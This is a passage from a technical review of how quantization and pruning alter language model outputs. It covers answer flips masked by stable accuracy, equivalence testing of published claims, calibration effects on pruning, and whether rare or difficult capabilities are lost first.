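About as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with what they call the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. Compression adds noise to the probabilities, and an answer changes when the noise is enough to swap the top two. For the largest Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore less stable, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones.

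If the model scores 60%, 3.0% of all items go from right to wrong, and wrong answers change on another 5.3%. The explanation therefore also requires 57% of those changed wrong answers to become right, so that gains balance losses. Picking at random among the other three options would give 33%. Dutta and colleagues note that the real share is usually higher because the options are not equally likely, but here it would have to be much higher. A share that high makes sense if the right answer was often the model's second choice.

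Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that intact and quantized models gave to each token of a Wikipedia text. The differences looked like roughly symmetric noise. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, so symmetric noise of any size leaves it unchanged. Dutta and colleagues offer this as an analogy because they don't know whether compression behaves like added noise.

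### Why a flip rate does not prove damage

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should imitate the original, so evaluations should measure how much the two differ. As support, they report results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded. Models with many flips did clearly worse than the intact models, so a high flip rate is at least a warning sign.

But answers also flip without any compression. Kübler and colleagues tested two rules of thumb drawn from Dutta and colleagues' figures. One flags a model if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and the other if at least 5% of its answers flip. The flip rule flagged the FP8 version of the 8B Llama, apparently a false alarm. Both rules missed a 70B Llama with 8-bit weights and activations, because its accuracy fell by 0.61 points and 4.2% of its answers flipped. By the paired test, the probability of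 such a surplus of broken items arising by chance was about 0.00001.

Flips can occur without any loss when a model is guessing. If a model guesses twice among four options, the chance that one guess is right and the other wrong is 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%. A model that guesses on a quarter of a benchmark would therefore show a flip rate of about 9.4% if compression only reshuffled its guesses. No single flip rate can serve as the threshold for damage, because the harmless rate depends on the task, the hardware and how often the model is unsure.

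The flip rate doesn't show whether answers changed for better or worse. The change in the average score equals the flip rate multiplied by the difference between the share of flips from wrong to right and the share from right to wrong. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction for quantized models. They find that the divergence between two models' outputs predicts the number more reliably than the direction. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, instead count the items that both models get right. This "correctness agreement" gives the same information as the flip rate once the two accuracies are known. If both models score 80% and both are right on 75% of the items, each is right on 5% that the other gets wrong, and the flip rate is 10%. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues also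 found that behaviour usually shifted when accuracy and perplexity did not.

### An atlas of 1,707 comparisons

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) asked how common such hidden changes are in published results. Singh collected item-by-item results that others had released and paired each quantized model with its original on each task. A model-task pair, or cell, counted only if at least 99% of the matching items used exactly the same prompt. For 36 other pairs, the two runs shared no items, so the published scores came from different questions.

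The 1,707 remaining cells cover models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. Most come from 2023 models that volunteers quantized and submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The rest come from newer Llama 3.1 models that one vendor, Red Hat, quantized and tested.

| | Volunteers' models (2023) | Red Hat's Llama 3.1 models |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
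| Median net change, up or down (points) | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Significant difference on a McNemar test | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Shown to be within 2 points of the original | 4.9% | 17.2% |

The median flip rate is about five times the median net change in both groups, although the newer models changed far less. This ratio depends partly on cell size. Most cells are single MMLU subjects, which average about 250 questions, so MMLU's median flip rate of 14% means about 34 flips per cell. If each flip were equally likely to break or heal an item, the numbers of broken and healed items would typically differ by about four, a ratio of eight or nine to one. The observed ratio is lower than that, so it is not in itself a sign of unusual cancellation. It is probably lower because some of the models really did get worse.

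In 145 cells, the compressed model's accuracy was exactly the same as the original's, but in 128 of these it got different items right. Half of the 145 had flip rates above 7%. The most extreme case was Baize, a 7-billion-weight chat model, on 198 questions of high-school geography. After compression, 34 answers (17.17%) changed from right to wrong and another 34 changed from wrong to right. The original model had answered 85 questions correctly, so the compressed one lost 40% of those right answers with no change in its score.

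Chance alone would produce an exact tie in about one cell in fourteen, because 34 fair coin tosses split evenly about 14% of the time and an odd number of tosses never does. Singh found ties in one cell in twelve, which is close to that rate. The ties still show that a score can stay the same when the answers change, but they aren't evidence that those 145 models are special.

Singh also compared two compression methods that a developer might choose between, GPTQ and AWQ, which both store weights with 4 bits and use calibration text. Singh applied both methods to four models, with five samples of calibration text for each model, and tested the results on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For one 7-billion-weight model, the two versions scored 74.3% and 73.7% on GSM8K, but their results differed on 17.7% of the items. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark,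 which method scored higher depended on the calibration sample. Small differences between published scores may therefore reflect chance differences in the calibration sample.

The scoring program can affect scores even more. In another trial, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Near-ties or lost abilities?

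None of this shows that the broken items have anything in common. They may be questions on which the intact model's answer was already uncertain. The top margins support this reading, and so does Kübler and colleagues' trimming experiment, in which 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization were on items where the intact model's own answers had varied between runs. In the atlas, only 6.1% of the Red Hat cells differed significantly from the original, and a 5% test would flag up to 5% by chance. For these newer models, most flips look like reshuffling. Among the older models, 26.5% of cells differed significantly, which is far too many to attribute to chance, but a real fall in a subject's score does not by itself show which ability declined.

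*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that the broken items follow a pattern. It classifies the first mistake in each failed solution to a maths problem. Mistakes of method and of execution, such as faulty arithmetic, made up a larger share of first mistakes on problems that the intact model solved and the quantized one failed than among failures in general. This fits a specific weakness in carrying out procedures. However, the intact model must have understood these problems well enough to solve them, so the quantized model's failures on them would tend to be slips even if the damage were random. Recording only the first mistake also hides any faulty reasoning later in the solution.

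Results for quantization may not apply to pruning. Quantization shifts nearly every weight a little, while pruning deletes low-importance weights and leaves many others untouched. An ability that depends on those low-importance weights might survive quantization but be lost to pruning. Singh's atlas contains no pruned models, and Singh warns against extending its figures to methods it does not cover. The pruned and distilled Llama in Kübler and colleagues' comparison flipped 21% of its answers, more than any of their working quantized models, but a single model is weak evidence.

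### Testing for equivalence

A McNemar test may find no significant loss because the benchmark is too small, so that result does not show that two models are equally good. Singh recommends supporting a claim of equivalence with a standard procedure called two one-sided tests. The developer first declares a tolerance $m$, for instance 2 points. One test must then rule out a loss of $m$ or more, and the other must rule out a gain of $m$ or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the developer can claim equivalence within $m$. This means that the 90% confidence interval for the change in score must lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

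Singh calculates the number of items needed as

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the flip rate. The first number sets the false-certification rate at 5%, and the second is meant to give 80% power if the true change is zero. With MMLU's median flip rate of 14%, a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,164 items and a tolerance of 1 point requires 8,656, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number.

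The formula gives too few items because it allows each test an 80% chance of success, but equivalence requires both tests to succeed. With 2,164 items, the observed change must be smaller than 0.68 points in either direction, and its standard error is 0.80 points. Two models with the same true accuracy would meet that condition only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula restores the intended 80% and raises every required item count by 39%.

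| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Items for 2 points (Singh) | Items for 2 points (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

The number of items needed depends on the flip rate, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many items. Even the corrected numbers are minimums, because certifying a model with a small real loss takes more items than certifying one with none.

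### What published claims report

Singh then examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the rules for inclusion. None of the other 16 came with a tolerance declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the six that included a number gave only the measured result. None came with item-by-item answers for the tasks it was based on, though three came with such answers for other tasks.

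Five of the claims gave too little information for any calculation. Singh checked the other 11 against a tolerance of 2 points, estimating their flip rates from the atlas because none had reported one. Ten used enough items. The original GPTQ paper used 1,838 but needed 2,010, and Singh treats it as undecided because 1,838 would have been enough at a slightly lower flip rate. With the corrected formula, it falls just short even at the low end of Singh's estimates, while the other ten still pass easily.

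The benchmarks behind most of these claims are therefore large enough, at least for a tolerance of 2 points, despite the common complaint that benchmarks are too small. An earlier version of the audit had found the benchmarks too small for four claims because Singh had treated the measured differences in the sources as promised tolerances. Singh later withdrew that reading.

Two of the ten adequate claims come from the Wanda and SparseGPT papers. For these claims, Singh had to use a flip rate of 11.9% from quantized models. Even at the pruned and distilled Llama's flip rate of 21%, the corrected requirement would be about 4,500 items, and the two papers used 18,904 and 12,410. The claims could still fail the test, however, and outside researchers cannot run it without the item-by-item answers.

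The largest change in Zhuang and colleagues' pilot audit was a 3.2-point fall for the OPT model on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Whether that fall is detectable depends on the flip rate, which the audit did not record. The detection limit of 4 points assumed that 10% of the answers flipped. If only 5% had flipped, the limit would be 2.8 points, and the fall would exceed it. Singh's median flip rate for WinoGrande is 9.2%, which gives a limit of about 3.8 points, so the fall probably remains inconclusive.

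The two larger models in the pilot lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points on all four benchmarks. No single loss was detectable, but if the results were independent, all eight scores would fall by chance only once in 256 times. The results were not independent, because each model's four scores came from the same weights. Still, the pattern may reflect a small real loss that readers would dismiss if they looked at each benchmark separately. Zhuang and colleagues also reworded the prompt for 50 MMLU questions, and scores varied by 2 to 10 points, in most cases more than the quantization effects they were looking for.

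### What a certified tolerance leaves open

Suppose a compressed model passes the equivalence test and its true average really is within the tolerance. If nothing else improved, the fall $w \times L$ that a single slice causes cannot exceed $m$, so the slice's loss satisfies

$$L \le \frac{m}{w}$$

| Slice's share of the benchmark | Largest possible loss, tolerance of 2 points | Largest possible loss, tolerance of 1 point |
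|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 5% | 40 points | 20 points |
| 2% | 100 points | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 100 points |

A tolerance of 2 points thus allows a model to completely lose any capability tested by less than 2% of the items. An average MMLU subject makes up 1.75% of the items. If compression reduced a model's score on such a subject from 90% to the 25% expected from guessing, its average over all 14,042 questions would fall by 1.14 points. At the usual flip rate, a model passes the equivalence test if its observed average falls by less than about 1.48 points, so this model would pass roughly 86% of the time.

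Tightening the tolerance to protect small slices requires many more test items. To rule out the loss of the drug-interaction capability, the tolerance would have to be below 0.16 points, which would take about 335,000 items at a flip rate of 10%. Even then, gains on other items could hide a larger loss.

With item-by-item records, a developer can calculate a limit on how many right answers any slice of a benchmark has lost. The loss cannot exceed the number of broken items in the whole benchmark, meaning those that went from right to wrong, however many wrong answers became right. If 12% of the answers flip and half of those are breaks, a slice that the intact model answered perfectly can have lost every right answer only if it makes up no more than 6% of the benchmark. That limit is loose, but the developer can also read the broken items to see what they are about. Readers of the 16 claims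 in Singh's audit can neither calculate the limit nor read the broken items, because the sources published no such records for the tasks in question.

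## What happens when low-importance components are removed

Singh's audit includes a claim from the Wanda paper. Sun and colleagues removed about half the weights from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, and its mean accuracy over seven tasks went from 67.08% to 67.03%. The removed weights may have been redundant, or they may have supported capabilities that the seven tasks hardly test. The second possibility is more worrying if rare capabilities tend to rely on weights with low importance scores.

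### Why rarely active inputs score low

Wanda's scores give one reason to expect this, because they depend on the norm of each weight's input over the calibration text. Suppose an input has the value $a$ on a share $f$ of the $T$ calibration tokens and is zero on the rest. Its norm is then

$$\lVert X_j \rVert_2 = \sqrt{fT a^2} = a\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{f}$$

and the scores of its weights are proportional to $\sqrt{f}$. If the input is active on one token in 10,000, its weights get a hundredth of the score they would get from an equally strong input that is always active. To make up the difference, a weight would have to be 100 times as large, or the input 100 times as strong when active.

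The following table compares such weights with the others that feed the same output. It assumes that all the other inputs are always active and equally strong, that weight sizes follow a normal distribution, and that Wanda removes half of the weights.

| Tokens on which the input is active | Relative score | Share of its weights that survive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 18% |
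| 1 in 10 | 0.32 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | practically none |

Real inputs are less uniform than this, and a rare input's weights are more likely to be kept if the inputs it is compared with are also active only occasionally. But the calibration text may miss a very rare input. Kurz and colleagues put the original Wanda calibration set at about 262,000 tokens. An input that is active on one token in a million, independently of the others, has a 77% chance of never being active in a sample of that size. All its weights would then score zero, however large they were.

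The square of Wanda's score for a weight equals the total squared change in the layer's output, across the calibration text, from removing that weight. A weight whose removal changes the output on only one token in 10,000 therefore gets the same score as one whose removal changes it a hundredth as much on every token. Average benchmark scores similarly discount rare capabilities. If an ability is rare in both the calibration text and the benchmark, pruning can remove the weights it needs, and the average score may not show the loss.

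The argument largely carries over to SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues show that its score reduces to the square of Wanda's if one ignores a small stabilising term and correlations between inputs. The argument is stronger for the second matrix of a feed-forward block, whose inputs are neuron activations, because many neurons are inactive on most text. It is weaker for matrices whose input is the vector passed from layer to layer, because models seem to spread each feature over many of that vector's numbers. Different features then keep each number active on nearly every token, so the weights that a rare feature depends on could have ordinary scores.

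The argument doesn't apply to magnitude pruning, which uses no data and so doesn't have $f$ in its score. (A weight with a rarely active input may stay small because it gets few useful updates in training, but that would be an effect of training, not of the score.) In practice, ignoring the data reduces accuracy more. With half the weights removed, the mean accuracy of the smallest first-generation Llama fell from 60.0% to 46.9% under magnitude pruning and to 54.2% under Wanda.

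### How calibration text changes what pruning keeps

If the calibration text determines which inputs look important, changing it should change what survives pruning. Kurz and colleagues tested this by pruning multilingual models to 50% sparsity with calibration text in seven languages. The clearest case is Swahili, which is not among the reported training languages of the Llama 3 model they used. The intact 8-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 11.6 on Swahili text. SparseGPT pruning raised this to 33.6 with English calibration text, but only to 16.1 with Swahili calibration text. Switching from English to Swahili calibration text raised the pruned model's perplexity on English only from 14.9 to 16.4.

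Part of the benefit may come from SparseGPT's adjustments to the surviving weights. But Wanda leaves those weights unchanged, and switching its calibration text from English to Swahili still lowered the pruned model's perplexity on Swahili from 42.1 to 28.7, so the choice of which weights to keep matters on its own.

Matching the calibration language to the test language improved task accuracy much less reliably. It gave the best result in 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8% for Aya 23, another multilingual model, compared with the 14% expected from picking one of the seven languages at random. On German factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, the intact Llama 3 scored 27.0 out of 100, while the pruned versions scored only 8.6 with English calibration, 10.3 with German and 10.4 with Chinese. Kurz and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves the dominant features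 of a language but not subtler ones that all languages share.

Kurz and colleagues also looked at individual neurons and found that pruning most disturbed the activity of those that respond mainly to one language. These neurons are active less often than the rest, so the $\sqrt{f}$ argument would predict this result. However, they also tend to have large outputs, which should raise the scores of the weights applied to those outputs. The study measured how often neurons were active but not which of these weights pruning removed.

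Other researchers have responded by broadening the calibration text. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) argues that text from a single domain biases importance scores towards that domain, so its method mixes natural language, code and mathematics. According to *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), calibration text at a single level of perplexity cannot support every capability, so it should include both predictable and surprising text.

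Specialised calibration text is not always better, even for its own subject. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), however, found a case where it was. The paper tested models that send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Calibrating on maths problems gave 40.8% on MathQA, a maths test, compared with 38.9% for general web text, but web text led on MMLU by 61.7% to 58.5%. A developer who looked only at the mean of the two tests would choose web text and score about two points lower on MathQA. But both pruned versions outscored the unpruned baseline on both tests, so these results are little evidence of what pruning destroys.

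### The Junk DNA hypothesis

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, tested whether small weights contribute to a model's performance in ways that easy tasks don't reveal. The name refers to stretches of the genome once thought useless, some of which turned out to regulate genes. Yin and colleagues varied task difficulty in six ways, using RoBERTa (an older model for classifying text) and Vicuna (an early open chat model).

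| What varied | Easier version | Harder version | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples for the task | Many | Few | RoBERTa |
| Answer options on MMLU | Two | Four | Vicuna 7B |
| Source text for a trivia question | Short passage | Long passage, or none | Vicuna 7B |
| Worked examples in an MMLU prompt | Five | None | Vicuna 7B |
| Gap between human and model accuracy | PIQA (everyday physics) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Vicuna 13B |
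| Form of the question | Multiple choice | Open factual question | Vicuna 7B |

Their main method, magnitude pruning, removed the smallest weights in one step without adjusting the others. They report that performance fell more on the harder version of a task in all six settings. For instance, Vicuna could lose 14% of its weights without losing any accuracy on MMLU when it was given five worked examples, but not when it was given none. On some tasks, removing just 10–20% of the weights caused a significant drop. Harder tasks were also affected more when the weights were pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda, whose advantage over magnitude pruning was greater on the easier tasks.

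Yin and colleagues then tested whether further training could repair the damage. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for individual tasks in four ways. In two, the small weights started at their original values and were either trained or frozen. In the other two, pruning set the small weights to zero, and they either stayed at zero or could become nonzero again during training. The versions that started with the original values did better. Even on the harder tasks, freezing up to 70% of the weights did not noticeably reduce performance, so the benefit seems to come from what the small weights had already learned rather than from the freedom to change them.

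Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but their experiment shows only that training on data for one task did not restore what pruning removed. Retraining on a broad body of text, as in Minitron, gives a network many more chances to relearn what it lost.

The contrast Yin and colleagues draw between pruning and quantization is also weaker than it looks. They measured how consistently damage grew with compression, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when every increase in compression makes performance worse. Across seven versions of two tasks, the correlation was at least 0.975 for pruning but only 0.32 to 0.87 for quantization. These figures do not show whether harder tasks suffer more. Under quantization, the correlation was higher for questions with four options (0.87) than for questions with two (0.67). They also report no clear pattern across difficulty in the quantized models'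 accuracy, but this does not show that quantization spares difficult abilities.

### Harder is not the same as rarer

None of the six settings varies how often an ability comes up in people's requests, training documents or benchmarks. An MMLU question, for example, needs the same fact whether it has two options or four. The study is therefore evidence about difficulty rather than rarity. A rare ability can be easy, such as recalling the capital of a tiny state, which takes no reasoning. To test rarity, researchers would have to vary the frequency while keeping the difficulty fixed. Comparisons of obscure and well-known facts come closer to doing this.

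Another problem is that Yin and colleagues measure damage by dividing the fall in accuracy by the intact model's accuracy, without correcting for guessing. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 70% when questions have two options and 55% when they have four. If pruning halves the share it can answer without guessing, the scores fall to 60% and 40%, which are relative drops of 14% and 27%. The damage seems almost twice as large on the harder, four-option version, although the model has lost the same ability in both cases.

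Guessing can't explain every result. Vicuna scored 78.35% on PIQA, which has two options, and 36.4% on OpenBookQA, which has four. Falling to chance would be a relative drop of 36% on PIQA and only 31% on OpenBookQA, yet Yin and colleagues still found the same pattern. They acknowledge a different weakness in this setting, which is that a task may be very hard but show little gap between humans and the model because both do badly on it.

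Newer models show a similar order of failure. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports that after structured pruning without retraining, accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems quickly drops to nearly zero, while accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions and simple science questions declines more gradually. But even uniform damage lowers accuracy more on problems that take many steps. If a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves the problem 92% of the time. If pruning lowers this to 90% per step, it solves the problem only 43% of the time. The eight-step task would fall by 49 points and a one-step task by nine, even if neither depended especially on small weights.

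In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues avoid both problems by using small image classifiers. They trained some networks to distinguish two similar handwritten digits, 7 and 9, and others to distinguish two dissimilar ones. Guessing gives 50% on either task, and neither involves a chain of written steps. When they removed the smallest weights, accuracy fell much faster on the similar digits. This supports the link between small weights and difficulty, at least in tiny networks. However, the 7s and 9s were not rare and each network learned only one task, so the experiment can't show that a network with many skills keeps the difficult ones in its small weights.

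### Low scores on components that matter

Importance scores are supposed to predict the effect of removing a component, so researchers can test them by removing components. Ye (2026) did this in *The Gradient-Causal Gap* with small transformers that learned to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones. Each transformer had 20 components, counting both attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Ye scored each component by its gradient, which shows how strongly the error would respond to small changes in the component's weights. To measure the component's actual importance, Ye replaced its output with that output's average and recorded the fall in accuracy.

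The rankings by gradient and by actual importance had a mean correlation of 0.73 for reversing and 0.32 for sorting, over ten networks each. In one sorting network, removing two components with low gradients but high actual importance cut accuracy on longer lists from 65% to 33%. Removing two with high gradients but low actual importance instead raised it to 68.5%. Ye calculated the gradients on the longer lists, so unsuitable calibration text can't explain the mismatch.

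The 32-point loss is less general than Ye's summary implies, because it comes from a single network, the one with the lowest correlation of the ten (−0.11). Ye also chose the two components partly because removing either alone was harmful, so the harm from removing both isn't surprising. Across all ten sorting networks, 33 components ranked at least six places higher in actual importance than in gradient. Two unrelated rankings would have produced about 52, so the gradients still carried some information. A small gradient may also mean that a component is already well tuned, which is why many pruning methods multiply the gradient by the weight. The experiment shows that a low-scoring component can be vital, but not how often that happens in a large language model.

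*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) scores each attention head by how much its removal makes a chosen set of tokens harder to predict. If those tokens are the final answer, which is the obvious choice, most heads score low in a model that reasons step by step, because the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning already and only has to copy it. In one distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, a single head out of 336 received 97% of the total importance, and the order of the others was close to arbitrary.

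Ranking heads by their scores on the reasoning tokens instead worked much better. Mishra removed heads in this order until each model had lost half its accuracy on GSM8K, which took 40 heads in the distilled model and 44 in an ordinary model of the same size. Removing the same number of heads using the answer-token ranking left accuracy another 27.6 and 32.2 points lower, respectively. The results for two larger models, with 7 billion weights each, were inconclusive, with differences of 20.5 and −1.1 points and wide margins of error.

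In both cases the score came from removing the head, which is about as direct as a measure of importance can be. Heads that the model needed for reasoning still ranked low, because Mishra had measured the effect on the wrong tokens. A score based on typical web text could underrate the components needed for a rare capability in the same way.

Mishra also found that the importance of single feed-forward neurons was too small to measure. Rankings from two halves of the calibration data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. Adding up the single-neuron estimates also gave poor predictions of what happened when a whole group was removed. For all 50 groups that Mishra examined, the totals implied that removal would make the reasoning easier to predict, but it became harder to predict for 45 of them. The single-neuron estimates relied on an approximation that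 had failed one of Mishra's checks, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The general problem applies to any score that considers components one at a time, because pruning removes thousands of low-scoring components together, and a group can be important even if each component in it seems unimportant.

The scores did help identify important neurons. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of neurons raised the average negative log-probability of the reasoning tokens by 0.70, whereas removing random neurons never raised it by more than 0.085, even when Mishra removed ten times as many.

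### Small singular values

Low-importance components can also be directions in a weight matrix. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies an input along it. Low-rank compression keeps the directions with the largest singular values and discards the rest, on the assumption that the discarded directions do little or are mostly noise.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested the assumption by deleting different parts of this ranking and measuring perplexity. Deleting the largest values did great harm in every type of matrix. But in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting some tenths with larger values. *SMoA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, summarises the same research as showing that this harm can be greatest after alignment or fine-tuning. Some of what a model learns late in training may therefore depend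 on directions that pruning by size would remove first.

This result is good evidence against treating the tail as noise, but it isn't evidence about rare capabilities. If the small directions mattered only for unusual inputs, removing them would hardly have changed perplexity on ordinary text. The tail in these matrices seems to support something common, so an average was enough to detect its loss.

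Yin and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma, Ash and Misra that discarding small directions from carefully chosen layers often improves a model's reasoning. But when Yin and colleagues reduced every layer of Vicuna by the same amount, the damage grew steadily, much as it did with pruning.

### Skills with no components of their own

The concern so far is based on the assumption that a capability depends on particular components, which pruning can remove while leaving the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They wanted to make small specialised models by keeping one skill and pruning the rest, which would be simple if every skill had its own neurons.

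Researchers first trained small networks on two skills, each of which required determining whether certain bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. They then removed as many of the neurons that mattered least to the first skill as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little retraining. Often the second skill partly returned too, although the retraining did not include it, so the two skills had evidently shared neurons. The amount of sharing depended on the network's random starting point, and in some networks pruning for one skill eliminated the other.

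Michaud and colleagues separated the two skills much more cleanly by training the networks further on the first skill, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. They could then prune further without harming the first skill, and could no longer recover the second at any level of sparsity. Whether a skill has its own tail of low-importance components may therefore depend on how developers prepare a model for pruning, as well as on its original training.

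Michaud and colleagues also pruned neurons from a Llama model with about a billion weights while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. Removing the neurons with the lowest importance for Python raised the error quickly, even when they removed few neurons, but a little more training on Python reversed the increase. After a moderate amount of this training, models that had lost random neurons did just as well. The model apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons. They used a simple pruning strategy and note that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

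Mishra found similar results for reasoning after trying to isolate neurons that matter for reasoning but not for other text. Removing the top 1% of these harmed reasoning less (an increase of 0.42 in the same measure) than removing the top 1% of generally important neurons (an increase of 0.70). Reasoning seems to depend largely on components that the model also uses for other things.

If rare capabilities also rely on components shared with common skills, light pruning would spare many of them because those components score high on importance. Heavier pruning would damage common skills as well, which would lower the average benchmark score. But Python and reasoning are both common, and a skill that appears in a dozen training documents might be stored quite differently. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python. Pruning removed some neurons that Python used,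 and a rare skill that relied on the same neurons would have lost them too. The retraining that restored Python performance included nothing to restore that skill.

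## Whether rare facts and unusual examples fail first

Researchers can also study what compression destroys by starting from the test items instead of the components. They sort the items by rarity or difficulty, compress the model, and compare how much its performance drops on each group.

### Image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied this question in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each level of sparsity, so that they could separate the effect of pruning from ordinary differences between training runs. They pruned the networks by gradually removing the smallest weights during training.

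For each class, the researchers subtracted each network's average accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then compared the results for the 30 pruned networks with those for the 30 unpruned ones. They also compared the two groups on individual images, and called an image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if the label that most pruned networks chose differed from the label that most unpruned networks chose.

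| Networks | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant change | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell by only 0.81 points, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some of these classes improved, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so pruning concentrated its damage in a small number of classes. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the test images, so even failing on every image in one class would hardly change the average.

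The smaller numbers in the table are weak evidence. Chance alone would make about 50 of the 1,000 classes look significant, so 58 or 68 is hardly more than noise. Many of the PIEs are probably noise too. Storing the weights with 16 bits left the average almost unchanged, but it produced more PIEs than removing 30% of the weights. When the 30 networks are split almost evenly on an image, changing one or two predictions can change the most common label.

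Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms classes less unevenly than pruning does, but they compare 8-bit networks with networks that had 90% of their weights removed. The fixed-point 8-bit networks had the same average accuracy as networks with 30% of their weights removed, yet quantization affected more classes than pruning did (119 versus 68).

The unpruned networks were right on only 39.81% of a sample of PIEs, compared with 76.75% of all test images. This gap shows that PIEs were hard before pruning, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost to pruning. A study in which 85 people described 1,230 images helps explain why PIEs were hard. About 20% of the PIEs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. A network that switches from "paddle" to "canoe" on a photograph of both has not lost an ability.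 But 44% of the PIEs, compared with 9% of other images, required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, which is a real skill that a network can lose.

Hooker and colleagues say the damage falls on the long tail of infrequent examples, but their ImageNet results are mostly about difficulty and ambiguity rather than rarity. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they report that PIEs were more common among photographs of people with attributes that are rare in the set.

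Pruning also hurt accuracy on distorted images. At 90% sparsity, the networks lost about 5% of their original accuracy on ordinary photographs, 8% on photographs with altered brightness and 40% on photographs with a kind of speckle called shot noise. The ordinary test set contains none of these artificial distortions, so its average could not reveal the extra loss.

### The same method on text

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the experiment with BERT, an older transformer language model that they trained further to classify text, and a BiLSTM, a language model design that predates transformers. They used eight pruning methods, removed between 20% and 99% of the weights, and again trained 30 networks for each setting. The four datasets were film reviews, news reports, summaries of scientific papers, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence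 follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The number of PIEs generally grew with sparsity. With the pruning method that best preserved accuracy overall, BERT's majority answer changed on 3% of the SNLI items at 20% sparsity, 5% at 50% and 13% at 90%. Tropeano and colleagues found that accuracy fell much further on the PIEs than on the whole test set, even at 20% and 50% sparsity, where mean accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that PIEs "bear most of the brunt" of pruning and that mean accuracy hides this effect.

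Much of this gap follows from the definition of a PIE. Suppose a researcher scores each group of 30 networks by its majority vote. Both groups give the same answer on every item that is not a PIE, so any change in accuracy must come from the PIEs. If accuracy falls by 1 point and PIEs make up 5% of the items, accuracy on the PIEs falls by 20 points, even if the PIEs have nothing else in common. Tropeano and colleagues averaged the accuracy of individual networks instead of counting votes, so this relationship is only approximate for their results, but one would still expect a large gap.

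Many PIEs had high scores on a measure of how far the model's probabilities were from the correct answer during training. Tropeano and colleagues call such examples influential because they cause large changes to the weights, but a high score also means that the example was difficult for the model. The text of SNLI's PIEs was also slightly harder for people to read. Averaged over the pruning methods, it was at most 1.03 times as hard on standard readability formulas and had up to 1.06 times as many difficult words.

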